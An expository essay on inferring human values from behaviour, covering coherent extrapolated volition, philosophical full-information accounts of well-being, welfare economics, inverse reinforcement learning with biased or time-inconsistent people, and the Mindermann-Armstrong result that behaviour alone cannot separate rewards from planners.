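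Yudkowsky meant CEV to be a starting point. One of the AI's first tasks would be to find out what people would want in place of CEV, and it might then replace itself. He admitted that the results could be bad. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to write a list of rights into the design because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He did consider letting one person inspect the outcome and switch the system off.

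### The same idea in philosophy and economics

Yudkowsky's essay cites no philosophers on the subject. He wrote that he began thinking this way when he read Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. But as Muehlhauser and Williamson point out, the idea goes back at least to 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what they would desire now if they could accurately foresee the consequences of everything they might do.

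The economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true preferences in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that result from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making decisions. Harsanyi thought social policy should serve true preferences, except antisocial ones such as malice and envy. He would therefore have ignored Fred's wish to kill Steve even if it were a true preference, whereas Yudkowsky excluded it because Fred himself would reject it.

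In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that a person could at least begin to carry out: imagine the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and see which desires survive. He called this cognitive psychotherapy. If Ruth pictured a sluggish afternoon whenever she thought of crisps, her craving might fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. If the craving survived, he would not object to it.

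Accounts like Brandt's define a person's good by what they would want if they were fully informed, but a fully informed person may not want to look for information that the actual person needs. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed version already knows the time and so has no wish to. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided the problem by asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who can drink milk or water. Milk would make him feel worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual one to want water. Atheist Ethicist's *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) adds that Lonnie could learn this from experience.

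In Railton's view, Lonnie's actual constitution and character determine what his informed self would want for him. According to *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, these facts make claims about Lonnie's good true. Like Yudkowsky's extrapolation, Railton's account therefore depends on facts about a person that may never show in their choices.

The part of volition about what sort of person Fred wants to be resembles an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In 1971 he described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The second desire is called second-order because it is about another desire. A different addict might not care which desires move him. Both might take the drug equally often, but only the first acts against his own will.

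### What Muehlhauser and Helm took from it

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly connected CEV with this literature. They warned, as Soares did a few years later, that a very powerful system could do terrible things by pursuing a goal exactly as stated. If its goal were to satisfy people's desires, for example, it might rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

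Programmers could not simply write down what people value, because people do not know their own values very well. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed using second-order desires to improve on people's present desires. In one of their examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. If people adjusted their desires and such wishes in light of each other, they might reach a stable state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

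Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that values in this state would be simpler, more consistent, and more alike across people than present ones. If one person wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, they may come to want more similar things. This example makes convergence look easy because it assumes a fact that would remove both desires. Muehlhauser and Helm left open how much people's values would converge in general, which method of extrapolation to use, and whose values to include.

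Muehlhauser and Helm also suggested starting with the brain system that pictures outcomes and plans for them, which neuroscientists distinguish from a simpler one that repeats whatever worked before. They thought the planning system might contain a "hidden" utility function, which behaviour doesn't consistently reveal because other systems also influence choices. Researchers could try to predict when the simpler system takes over, instead of treating inconsistent choices as random errors. If Ruth buys crisps out of habit, they would discount the purchase. But if she pictures eating them and the afternoon that follows, and still wants the crisps, the distinction gives researchers no reason to discount her choice.

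### Could anyone be fully informed?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the informed-preference approach unworkable. One difficulty is that an informed person's views change over time, so their informed selves at different times may give conflicting advice. Favouring the self from a particular date seems arbitrary.

Sobel also argued that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. One remedy is to have the informed self live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that remembering a life after living many others may be very different from living it, so the informed self could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the informed self mad. And an informed self used to a nearly perfect existence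 might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury.

In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati argued that a person's better-informed self may be like a stranger to them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how this feels to them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may care no more about that self's advice than someone who hates chocolate cares about what an imaginary chocolate lover wants.

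Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Choosing a life of sympathy over a life of indifference to others changes a person's tastes, because the person develops some sensibilities and suppresses others, whereas choosing peach ice cream over liquorice does not. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that they would have no character left on which to base a preference.

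Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also pointed out that her objections apply only to accounts that require complete information. If "fully informed" meant knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues from Railton's own definition that an informed self could reasonably want Lonnie to want something only if it could reliably convey the necessary information to him. This condition would exclude most of what Yudkowsky called long-distance volitions.

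Other replies address the claim that the informed self is a stranger. Beaulieu (1997) counts a person's ideals among their motives, so the account can draw on what the woman would like to become as well as what moves her now. This helps only if she wants to be kinder. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting principle that nothing can be good for someone who cannot care about it.

### A parliament of possible selves

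Muehlhauser and Williamson replied that CEV has a different purpose. Philosophers such as Railton were defining what is good for a person, and one clear counterexample can refute a definition. An AI would use CEV to estimate what is good for people, and an estimate can be useful without being perfect. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, likewise argues that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that no way of making moral decisions could meet.

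Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrated this with a model based on an idea of Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of a person, who start from different times and develop in different ways, then vote and trade concessions in a parliament. The model allows for disagreement between the versions, and no version has to live several lives and forget them.

Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged that some problems remain. No member of the parliament has had all the relevant experiences. If most ways of developing would drive the person insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. Very detailed simulations might also be people themselves, whom the AI could wrong. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

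The parliament also does little about members who think the actual person would be better off dead. In his comment, Yudkowsky traced this judgement to a known inconsistency in how people evaluate outcomes. They compare an outcome with what they are used to, and a loss typically feels about twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. An adviser with consistent values would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss just because its own was better.

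Yudkowsky also questioned whether living a life makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he didn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. That seems right, but it means someone has to decide which experiences inform a person and which corrupt their judgement. A version of Ruth who has eaten crisps every day for ten years knows a lot about them, but may also crave them more.

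Calling CEV an estimate leaves open what it estimates. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch raised a similar problem for the view that a person's desires make things good for them. He asked why, if desires determine what is good, anyone should want to correct them first. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so a watch with a flat battery can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, and we would not have that reason to charge it.

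Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defended correcting desires, despite his earlier criticism of full-information accounts. He compared it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. Testers with no view about which flavour should win still have the person cleanse their palate between samples, so that each reaction is to that flavour. Information similarly ensures that a person's desire is for the option as it really is. This explains why a helper should correct Fred's belief about the boxes, but not why a helper should imagine him without his hatred, since Fred may fully understand what killing Steve would involve.

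### Welfare economics without ideal advisers

Economists face a version of the same problem when people choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rank options without guessing what anyone would want under ideal conditions. They recorded the options available in each choice, together with any circumstance that might affect the choice without changing the options, such as the order of a menu or the time at which the person decides. An option x then ranks above y if

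y ∉ C(X, d) for every set of options X that contains both x and y, and every circumstance d,

where C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose from X in circumstance d. In other words, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose Ruth picks nuts when she chooses Monday's snack on Sunday evening, but crisps when she chooses at four o'clock on Monday. She never goes without if she can have either, so both snacks rank above having no snack, but neither ranks above the other. A friend who followed this ranking would know to buy Ruth a snack, but not which one. Bernheim and Rangel proved that, with data on enough sets of options, a ranking of this kind contains no cycles.

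To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel allowed economists to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, Americans in Britain sometimes look left and step into traffic coming from the right, but we don't conclude that they want to be hit. Economists can discard Fred's request for box A for the same reason, and Ruth's weekday purchase too if she misjudged the odds of a sluggish afternoon. But if she knew the odds and was simply hungry, she didn't misunderstand anything, and economists must count both her choices.

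In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised economists who try to remove errors from people's choices. They argued that these economists picture a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Infante and colleagues saw no psychological evidence for such an agent.

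Customers in a cafeteria may tend to take whichever food is most prominently displayed. Even a customer with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control may find cake more appealing when it is at the front of the counter, and fruit more appealing when the fruit is there. This customer has made no error, so correcting errors won't reveal a single preference between cake and fruit. Psychologists who think people construct many preferences at the moment of choice would expect this.

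The criticism applies most directly to the hidden utility function that Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to find in the brain, which is almost literally an inner rational agent. It applies less to the ranking Bernheim and Rangel build before discarding any choices, because that ranking leaves options unranked where choices conflict. Yudkowsky's proposal falls somewhere in between, because the AI would look for a coherent volition, but he wanted it to stop or call a programmer rather than guess if there was too much spread and muddle.

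Hausman, who had defended economists' use of subjective preferences, replied to Infante and colleagues that an economist can correct some of a person's mistakes without assuming that there is a perfectly consistent agent inside that person. A helper can give Fred box B because he wants the diamond, even if there is no fact about what he would want for lunch.

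## Systematic human error and attempts to model it

A helper has to recognise someone's mistakes before correcting them. People repeat many of their mistakes in the same direction, but the Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random. If mistakes were random, an observer who watched for long enough would see the person choose the better option more often than the worse one. An observer who assumes this will take repeated mistakes for preferences.

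Suppose that Ruth would rather eat nuts but gives in to temptation and buys crisps every weekday. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that nuts are worth 0.5 more to her than crisps or 0.5 less. With β at 4, the observer expects people to buy the snack they prefer about 88% of the time, so each packet of crisps multiplies the odds that Ruth prefers crisps by about 7.4. By Friday the observer puts the odds that she prefers crisps at about 22,000 to 1, and another week of the same purchases would only make the observer more confident in this mistake.

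### Random deviations and competing systems in the brain

*Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) was an early attempt to learn from inconsistent people. It treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. Nielsen and Jensen pointed out that standard learning methods required one utility function to account for everything a person did. Real behaviour rarely fits one, so these methods may find only a trivial utility function. One of Nielsen and Jensen's two algorithms learns from a batch of past decisions, and the other adapts as a person's preferences change. Both approached the true function after very few observations, which is a good result if the deviations are random.

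Muehlhauser and Helm hoped instead to trace the inconsistency to competing systems in the brain. Muehlhauser's post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* explains these systems using a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. Dayan describes a planning system, a habitual system and a Pavlovian system, which produces automatic approach and withdrawal. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone poisons the cheese, the habitual system still prompts it to press the lever. The Pavlovian system makes animals run towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for the food to recede as they approach.

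Muehlhauser was inclined to accept the planning system's preferences as his values and reject the output of the other two. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the systems interact, or whether the planning system uses anything like a consistent utility function.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of this answer because it would make extrapolating people's values so much easier. He imagined someone discovering afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. Commenters on the post added that evolution had shaped only the combined output of the three systems, so there was no reason to trust one alone. They also said that people may get much of their enjoyment from instinct and habit, so a world built to satisfy their plans might not be much fun to live in.

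### How people infer each other's goals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduced a theory of how people choose between explanations of each other's odd behaviour. In its opening example, a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and be hurrying to the next one. The theory uses the same calculation as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with goals in place of reward functions.

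To test the theory, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a small circle, supposedly an alien, moving through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a wall had a gap in it, and when the circle went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal that was closer through the gap. The same path didn't make that goal seem less likely when the wall was solid. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point.

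The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of four models:

| Model | How it explains a detour | Correlation with judgements made during the path | Correlation with judgements made afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Random noise | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | A change of mind | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A goal with possible stops on the way | An errand | 0.93 | 0.58 |
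| Latest move only | It ignores the earlier path | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with one fixed goal fitted the first set of judgements best when β was 0.5, compared with 2 for the model in which the goal can change. An observer who doesn't allow for a change of goal has to assume that the circle moves much more randomly. So some apparent noise may come from the observer considering too few explanations.

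The simple rule in the bottom row did almost as well as the best model. It failed mainly when the latest move was compatible with two goals and the earlier path favoured one of them. In two such cases, people rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule gave them about equal probabilities. This is reasonable evidence that people take the whole path into account, at least in simple mazes. It doesn't show that their conclusions are correct, because the circles had no real goals to discover. The models also treated the circle as knowing the layout of the maze, so they could not represent it as having a false belief.

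*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) modelled how an observer decides whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another, for instance in getting up a hill. Owain Evans and Noah Goodman, who both contributed to the paper, later worked with Andreas Stuhlmüller on inferring the preferences of people who make systematic errors.

### Why a preference can reverse as the moment approaches

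One of those errors is planning to avoid cake and then eating it, as dieters often do. Some psychologists explain it as a conflict between deliberate and emotional systems in the brain, much as Muehlhauser did. Others explain it by hyperbolic discounting, the theory that the value people place on a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. In a simple version, people divide a reward's value by one plus the delay before they get it.

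Suppose crisps are worth 5 to Ruth as soon as she eats them. Nuts are worth 8, but she gets the benefit two steps later, when she feels well in the afternoon.

| Steps until she could eat the crisps | Present value of crisps | Present value of nuts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| 2 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 8/5 = 1.60 |
| 1 | 5/2 = 2.50 | 8/4 = 2.00 |
| 0 | 5/1 = 5.00 | 8/3 = 2.67 |

Ruth prefers nuts when she is three steps away from the machine, but prefers crisps by a wide margin when she reaches it. She has learned nothing new in between, and neither snack has become better or worse.

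A constant discount factor γ can't produce this reversal. At a distance of d steps, Ruth would compare 5γᵈ with 8γᵈ⁺². Dividing both by γᵈ leaves 5 and 8γ², so her choice would be the same at every distance. An observer who assumes constant discounting therefore has to treat either her plan or her purchase as noise.

### The diner who passes the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into an algorithm for inferring preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One diner passes up the nearer doughnut shop, takes the shortest route towards the café, then goes into the other doughnut shop on the way. This route is inefficient whichever food the diner prefers. Another diner takes a longer route to the café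 that avoids the second doughnut shop.

The algorithm can explain the first diner as naive. A naive person discounts hyperbolically but expects to keep the preferences they have now, so the diner sets out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. The second diner may be sophisticated, which means they discount in the same way but correctly predict their later choices.

The model gives an action a, taken in state s at a delay of d steps, the expected utility

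EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and k sets how strongly the person discounts. Whenever they actually act, d is 0. A naive planner predicts a′ by assuming that they will apply a delay of d + 1 when they get there. A sophisticated planner predicts it with a delay of 0, which is the delay they will in fact apply.

An observer can use the first diner's route to put bounds on how much the diner values the café. Suppose doughnuts are worth 5 on arrival, the second doughnut shop is three steps from the start, and the café is two steps beyond it. Take k to be 1, and ignore noise and the nearer branch. If the café is worth V, a naive diner sets out for it only if V/6 is more than 5/4, and gives in at the doughnut shop only if V/3 is less than 5. So V must be between 7.5 and 15, which means the diner prefers the café, but not by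 enough to resist the doughnuts once they are close.

If the safe route is one step longer, a sophisticated diner takes it only if V/7 is more than 5/4, which means V must be more than 8.75. V must also be less than 15, because someone who valued the café at more than that could walk past the doughnuts without being tempted.

But the second diner may not have been avoiding doughnuts. If the noodle shop was closed, the diner could have gone there thinking it was open and then settled for the café. The algorithm therefore allows for different explanations by assigning prior probabilities to the person's utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting, level of noise and type (naive, sophisticated or free of time discounting). It then updates all of these together on the observed route.

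Evans and colleagues modelled each type of person as a short program that makes choices, and used general-purpose software to infer preferences from those choices. Researchers can add another bias by changing the program, without devising a new inference method.

In a test with three episodes, the diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The algorithm nevertheless gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the diner preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

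### Comparing the algorithm with human judges

The researchers then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the diner had accurate information and had already seen the diner go to the café twice. Each rated four explanations of one of the two routes. Giving in to temptation received the highest ratings for the first route, and avoiding temptation received the highest for the second.

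In the second experiment, 31 participants for the first route and 40 for the second wrote their own explanations, without knowing whether the diner was well informed. For each route, the algorithm and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation. Both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop more than the other, over time inconsistency. The algorithm ranked time inconsistency lower because it produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

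In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. The paper compares this with the algorithm's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may well be evenly divided. The result suggests that people don't simply count visits, but it is weak evidence that they would usually infer a preference for the café.

Human judges are also an imperfect standard. They may agree with the algorithm because both are right, or because both reflect the same common-sense view of doughnuts and vegetarian food. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for later work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, one aim of their project was to investigate whether the approach could let an AI learn all human values.

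### What a model of a person can leave out

An algorithm that allows for temptation and false beliefs will still go wrong if it leaves out something else that matters. A model is misspecified when its assumptions about the observed person are false. In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described several ways misspecification can mislead an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning.

The observer may be wrong about which actions are possible. If the slot for nuts is jammed and the observer doesn't know it, Ruth will seem to be avoiding nuts. The observer also has to decide what counts as an action. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. It isn't obvious whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values, but software that labels actions in a video will either count it as an action or leave it out.

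The observer may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew might conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting might conclude that someone who often resets their passwords enjoys doing so. An observer who knows less than the person may also mistake a sensible plan for a foolish one.

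Procrastination shows how badly a model can infer someone's values when it treats all their errors as random. A woman has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. If her preferences were consistent over time, she would either write it on the first day, since finishing early is slightly better, or never write it. Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on this behaviour. After she had waited six days, the model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it on the last day, that probability returned to about where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to random error. The other model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

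She could care a lot and still wait. Suppose the work has a value of −1 to her and the finished paper has a value of 4, which she receives two days after doing the work. If she divides each value by one plus the delay in days, working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5. She makes the same comparison every day and keeps waiting until the last possible day, when she writes the paper because 0.33 is better than nothing.

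Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two of the days wrong for some other reason will score only 98%. Researchers who choose the model with better predictions will choose the one that is wrong about what the person wants. That model will also predict that the person would continue the boring work even if a shortcut to the goal became available.

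The details of how someone works might reveal their goal, which would favour the better model. Steinhardt and Evans thought this objection was reasonable, but evidence from language modelling made them cautious. Sentences have a tree-like structure in linguistic theory, yet models that used trees had predicted the next word less well than models that ignored them. They suggested giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to a person's goals.

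Suitable data may also be scarce. Companies have short records of many people, but few records that follow one person through a whole plan. A website might record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that followed.

Some errors would remain even with unlimited data. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or is sure he would start again. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in real situations and in many imaginary ones. Steinhardt and Evans argued that the theory might still be false, and that an AI helping Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

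They thought the choices people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period were a more promising source of evidence. An observer would then have to predict only those choices. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of volition, and it has the same difficulty of deciding which conditions make a choice a better guide to a person's values. For example, Bob might think about smoking for a month, remain in denial and conclude that he should carry on.

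### Learning the errors from data

The forum post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* proposes taking an ideal decision maker, weakening it with every bias psychologists have documented, and then looking for the utility function that best explains what people do. Evans and colleagues did something similar for two kinds of error. As the post points out, the main weakness of this approach is that any bias missing from the list will end up in the utility function. An AI that used this function would try to satisfy the bias as if it were a value.

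One alternative in the post is to learn the biases from data. Researchers could pay people to perform tasks with simple, known goals, record everything they do, and work out how they make decisions. They could then use this knowledge to infer people's goals in other tasks. The post gives a pessimistic estimate that a complete model would need tens of petabytes of data, assuming that people's decisions can depend on every detail of the brain's state.

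In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the rule that turns a person's rewards into actions. In one version, the network first learned from tasks whose rewards were known. In another, the researchers started from the assumption that the person's planning was close to optimal. Some such information or assumption is needed because, as Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018, behaviour alone does not determine both the planner and the rewards.

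Shah and colleagues ran tests on simulated people with known biases, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated planning, and using it in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

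The first version also relies on people making the same errors in tasks with known goals as they do elsewhere. That may be true of someone who misjudges distances in a maze, but it is less likely for Ruth, because a laboratory task with a cash prize may not tempt her the way crisps do at four o'clock.

### How wrong can a model be?

A helper may not need a perfect model of Ruth's errors. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how far behaviour can differ from an observer's model before the observer draws wrong conclusions about rewards.

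An observer who fits the Boltzmann model to a person's exact choice frequencies will always conclude that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. The observer therefore identifies the best policy whenever the person chooses the best action most often in each state, even if the person's errors don't follow the pattern the model assumes. If Ruth prefers nuts and buys them 60% of the time, the observer will infer her preference correctly whatever pattern her other purchases follow, but will get it wrong if temptation reduces the figure to 40%.

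The standard models are much less robust when the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or how the environment works. In Rust's earlier study of bus engines, for example, the maintenance costs he inferred depended heavily on how far ahead he assumed the manager planned.

Skalse and Abate were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which measures the size of the errors. They found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. This could happen when a person's choices are nearly balanced. If Ruth buys nuts 51% of the time, a model that is off by two percentage points can reverse the conclusion about which snack she prefers. This hardly matters if she is almost indifferent. But if she strongly prefers nuts and faces an almost equally strong temptation,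 the same error would lead a helper to bring her the wrong snack every day.

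## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from errors

An observer with more data and a better model of Ruth could avoid some of these mistakes. In 2015 Christiano asked whether unlimited data would prevent them all. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the practical difficulties, but he thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

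A complete table of Ruth's behaviour would list what she would buy at every price and hour, and how she would explain each choice if asked. No model could predict her better, but a machine that followed the table would still repeat her mistakes. Programmers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but they can't identify which entries are mistakes that way. Christiano therefore called the model of mistakes "the main affair", not an afterthought.

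He expected such a model to be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. If someone found a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thought it would most likely be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone building a helper wants to know. Cognitive science might supply a better answer, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was badly defined. He cared about the problem because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions and good imitations of experts without solving it.

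### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes among machines that learn what a person wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. For months or years it might pursue goals unlike the ones the person would have chosen. A narrow learner works out what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only errors that the person would recognise as errors.

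A narrow helper would infer that Ruth wants a snack at four o'clock and doesn't want to take the last packet of crisps. An ambitious one would have to work out how much her enjoyment of crisps should weigh against her health at seventy. It would also have to deal with questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's.

Christiano thought the narrow approach looked much more tractable, but he saw an obvious objection, which was that machines will eventually make far better long-term plans than people do, and people will want to use those plans. He replied that some of the things people want now are very general, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding their own wishes better. A machine could pursue these aims with all its ability and leave the harder questions to its users.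 It could also help people deliberate and remove errors from their reasoning, and their conclusions could then define what is valuable. The machine would still have to learn a robust concept of "control".

Rohin Shah used the distinction to organise a 2018 series of essays, which reprinted Christiano's discussion of easy goal inference. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he assumed unlimited computing power and data, including recordings of what people do when placed in simulated worlds with false memories. He made this assumption to ask whether ambitious value learning could even define what an AI should do, and said he would argue that it was probably the wrong aim.

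His *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) adds that an AI can't avoid the problem by staying uncertain about its utility function. Once it has learned everything it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is itself a single utility function. If the candidates come from a wrong account of human mistakes, their average will be wrong too.

### Any reward fits any policy

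Mindermann and Armstrong proved a theorem that formalises Christiano's worry. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's problem, the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to divide it into R and p.

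The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes them compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The observer therefore cannot use Ruth's behaviour to rule out any reward function without first ruling out some planners.

Suppose Ruth orders nuts rather than crisps on Sunday evening, but buys crisps rather than nuts at four o'clock on Monday. In a sensible account, nuts are worth 1 to her and crisps 0 on both occasions, but hunger adds 2 to the appeal of crisps at four o'clock. The table compares this account with four others, giving the reward for nuts first and then the reward for crisps. The last column shows what a helper who maximised those rewards would buy.

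| Account of Ruth | Rewards on Sunday | Rewards at four o'clock | How she chooses | What the helper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest reward, after adding 2 to crisps at four o'clock | Nuts both times |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nuts on Sunday and crisps at four, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward | Nuts, then crisps |
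| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest immediate reward | Crisps, then nuts |
| Tempted, with the signs reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Reverses the sign of each reward, then chooses as the tempted Ruth does | Crisps both times |

Mindermann and Armstrong called the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent Ruth wants nothing and acts mechanically. The greedy Ruth wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy Ruth wants to do the opposite and fails every time. The pair in the bottom row comes from a more general method. For any planner p, Mindermann and Armstrong defined −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. The two changes of sign cancel, so if (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it as well.

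All five accounts fit both of Ruth's choices, and together they recommend every possible combination of snacks. Observing more choices would not narrow down her rewards, because each new choice adds an entry to her policy, and the observer can build all five accounts again for the longer policy. Amin and Singh showed that new choices can narrow down the rewards when the observer knows that the person is choosing optimally.

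### How badly could a helper do?

A helper who can't discover the rewards might still look for a policy that works tolerably well whatever they are. Mindermann and Armstrong adapted a result about this from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Ruth's helper sees a policy that may not be the best one for her, instead of the possibly false reward signal that Everitt's agent sees.

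The regret of a policy is the difference between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. If V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π, then

Reg(π, R) = max_π′ V(π′, R) − V(π, R).

For any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the policy's regret at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have. The proof uses the reward function R with the widest gap between the best possible total reward, M, and the worst, m. If the helper's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the best possible total becomes −m and the policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the greatest regret any policy could have, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

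For a single snack with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, as when a helper buys crisps for someone who values nuts at 1 and crisps at −1. A helper who has never observed Ruth can keep the expected regret to at most 1 by tossing a coin, and no helper can guarantee a lower expected regret.

Nobody would help a friend by tossing coins, because everybody assumes something about how people choose. A Bayesian observer has to make this assumption explicit. The probability of Ruth's policy given a reward function is

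P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no value until the observer assigns a prior probability P(p) to each planner. Not every prior helps. If the observer considers each planner exactly as likely as its reverse, then R and −R make Ruth's behaviour equally probable, and watching her for a lifetime will leave the odds between them where they started.

### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

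Occam's razor, the standard rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, does not rule out the indifferent planner, even though that planner looks contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and found that the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

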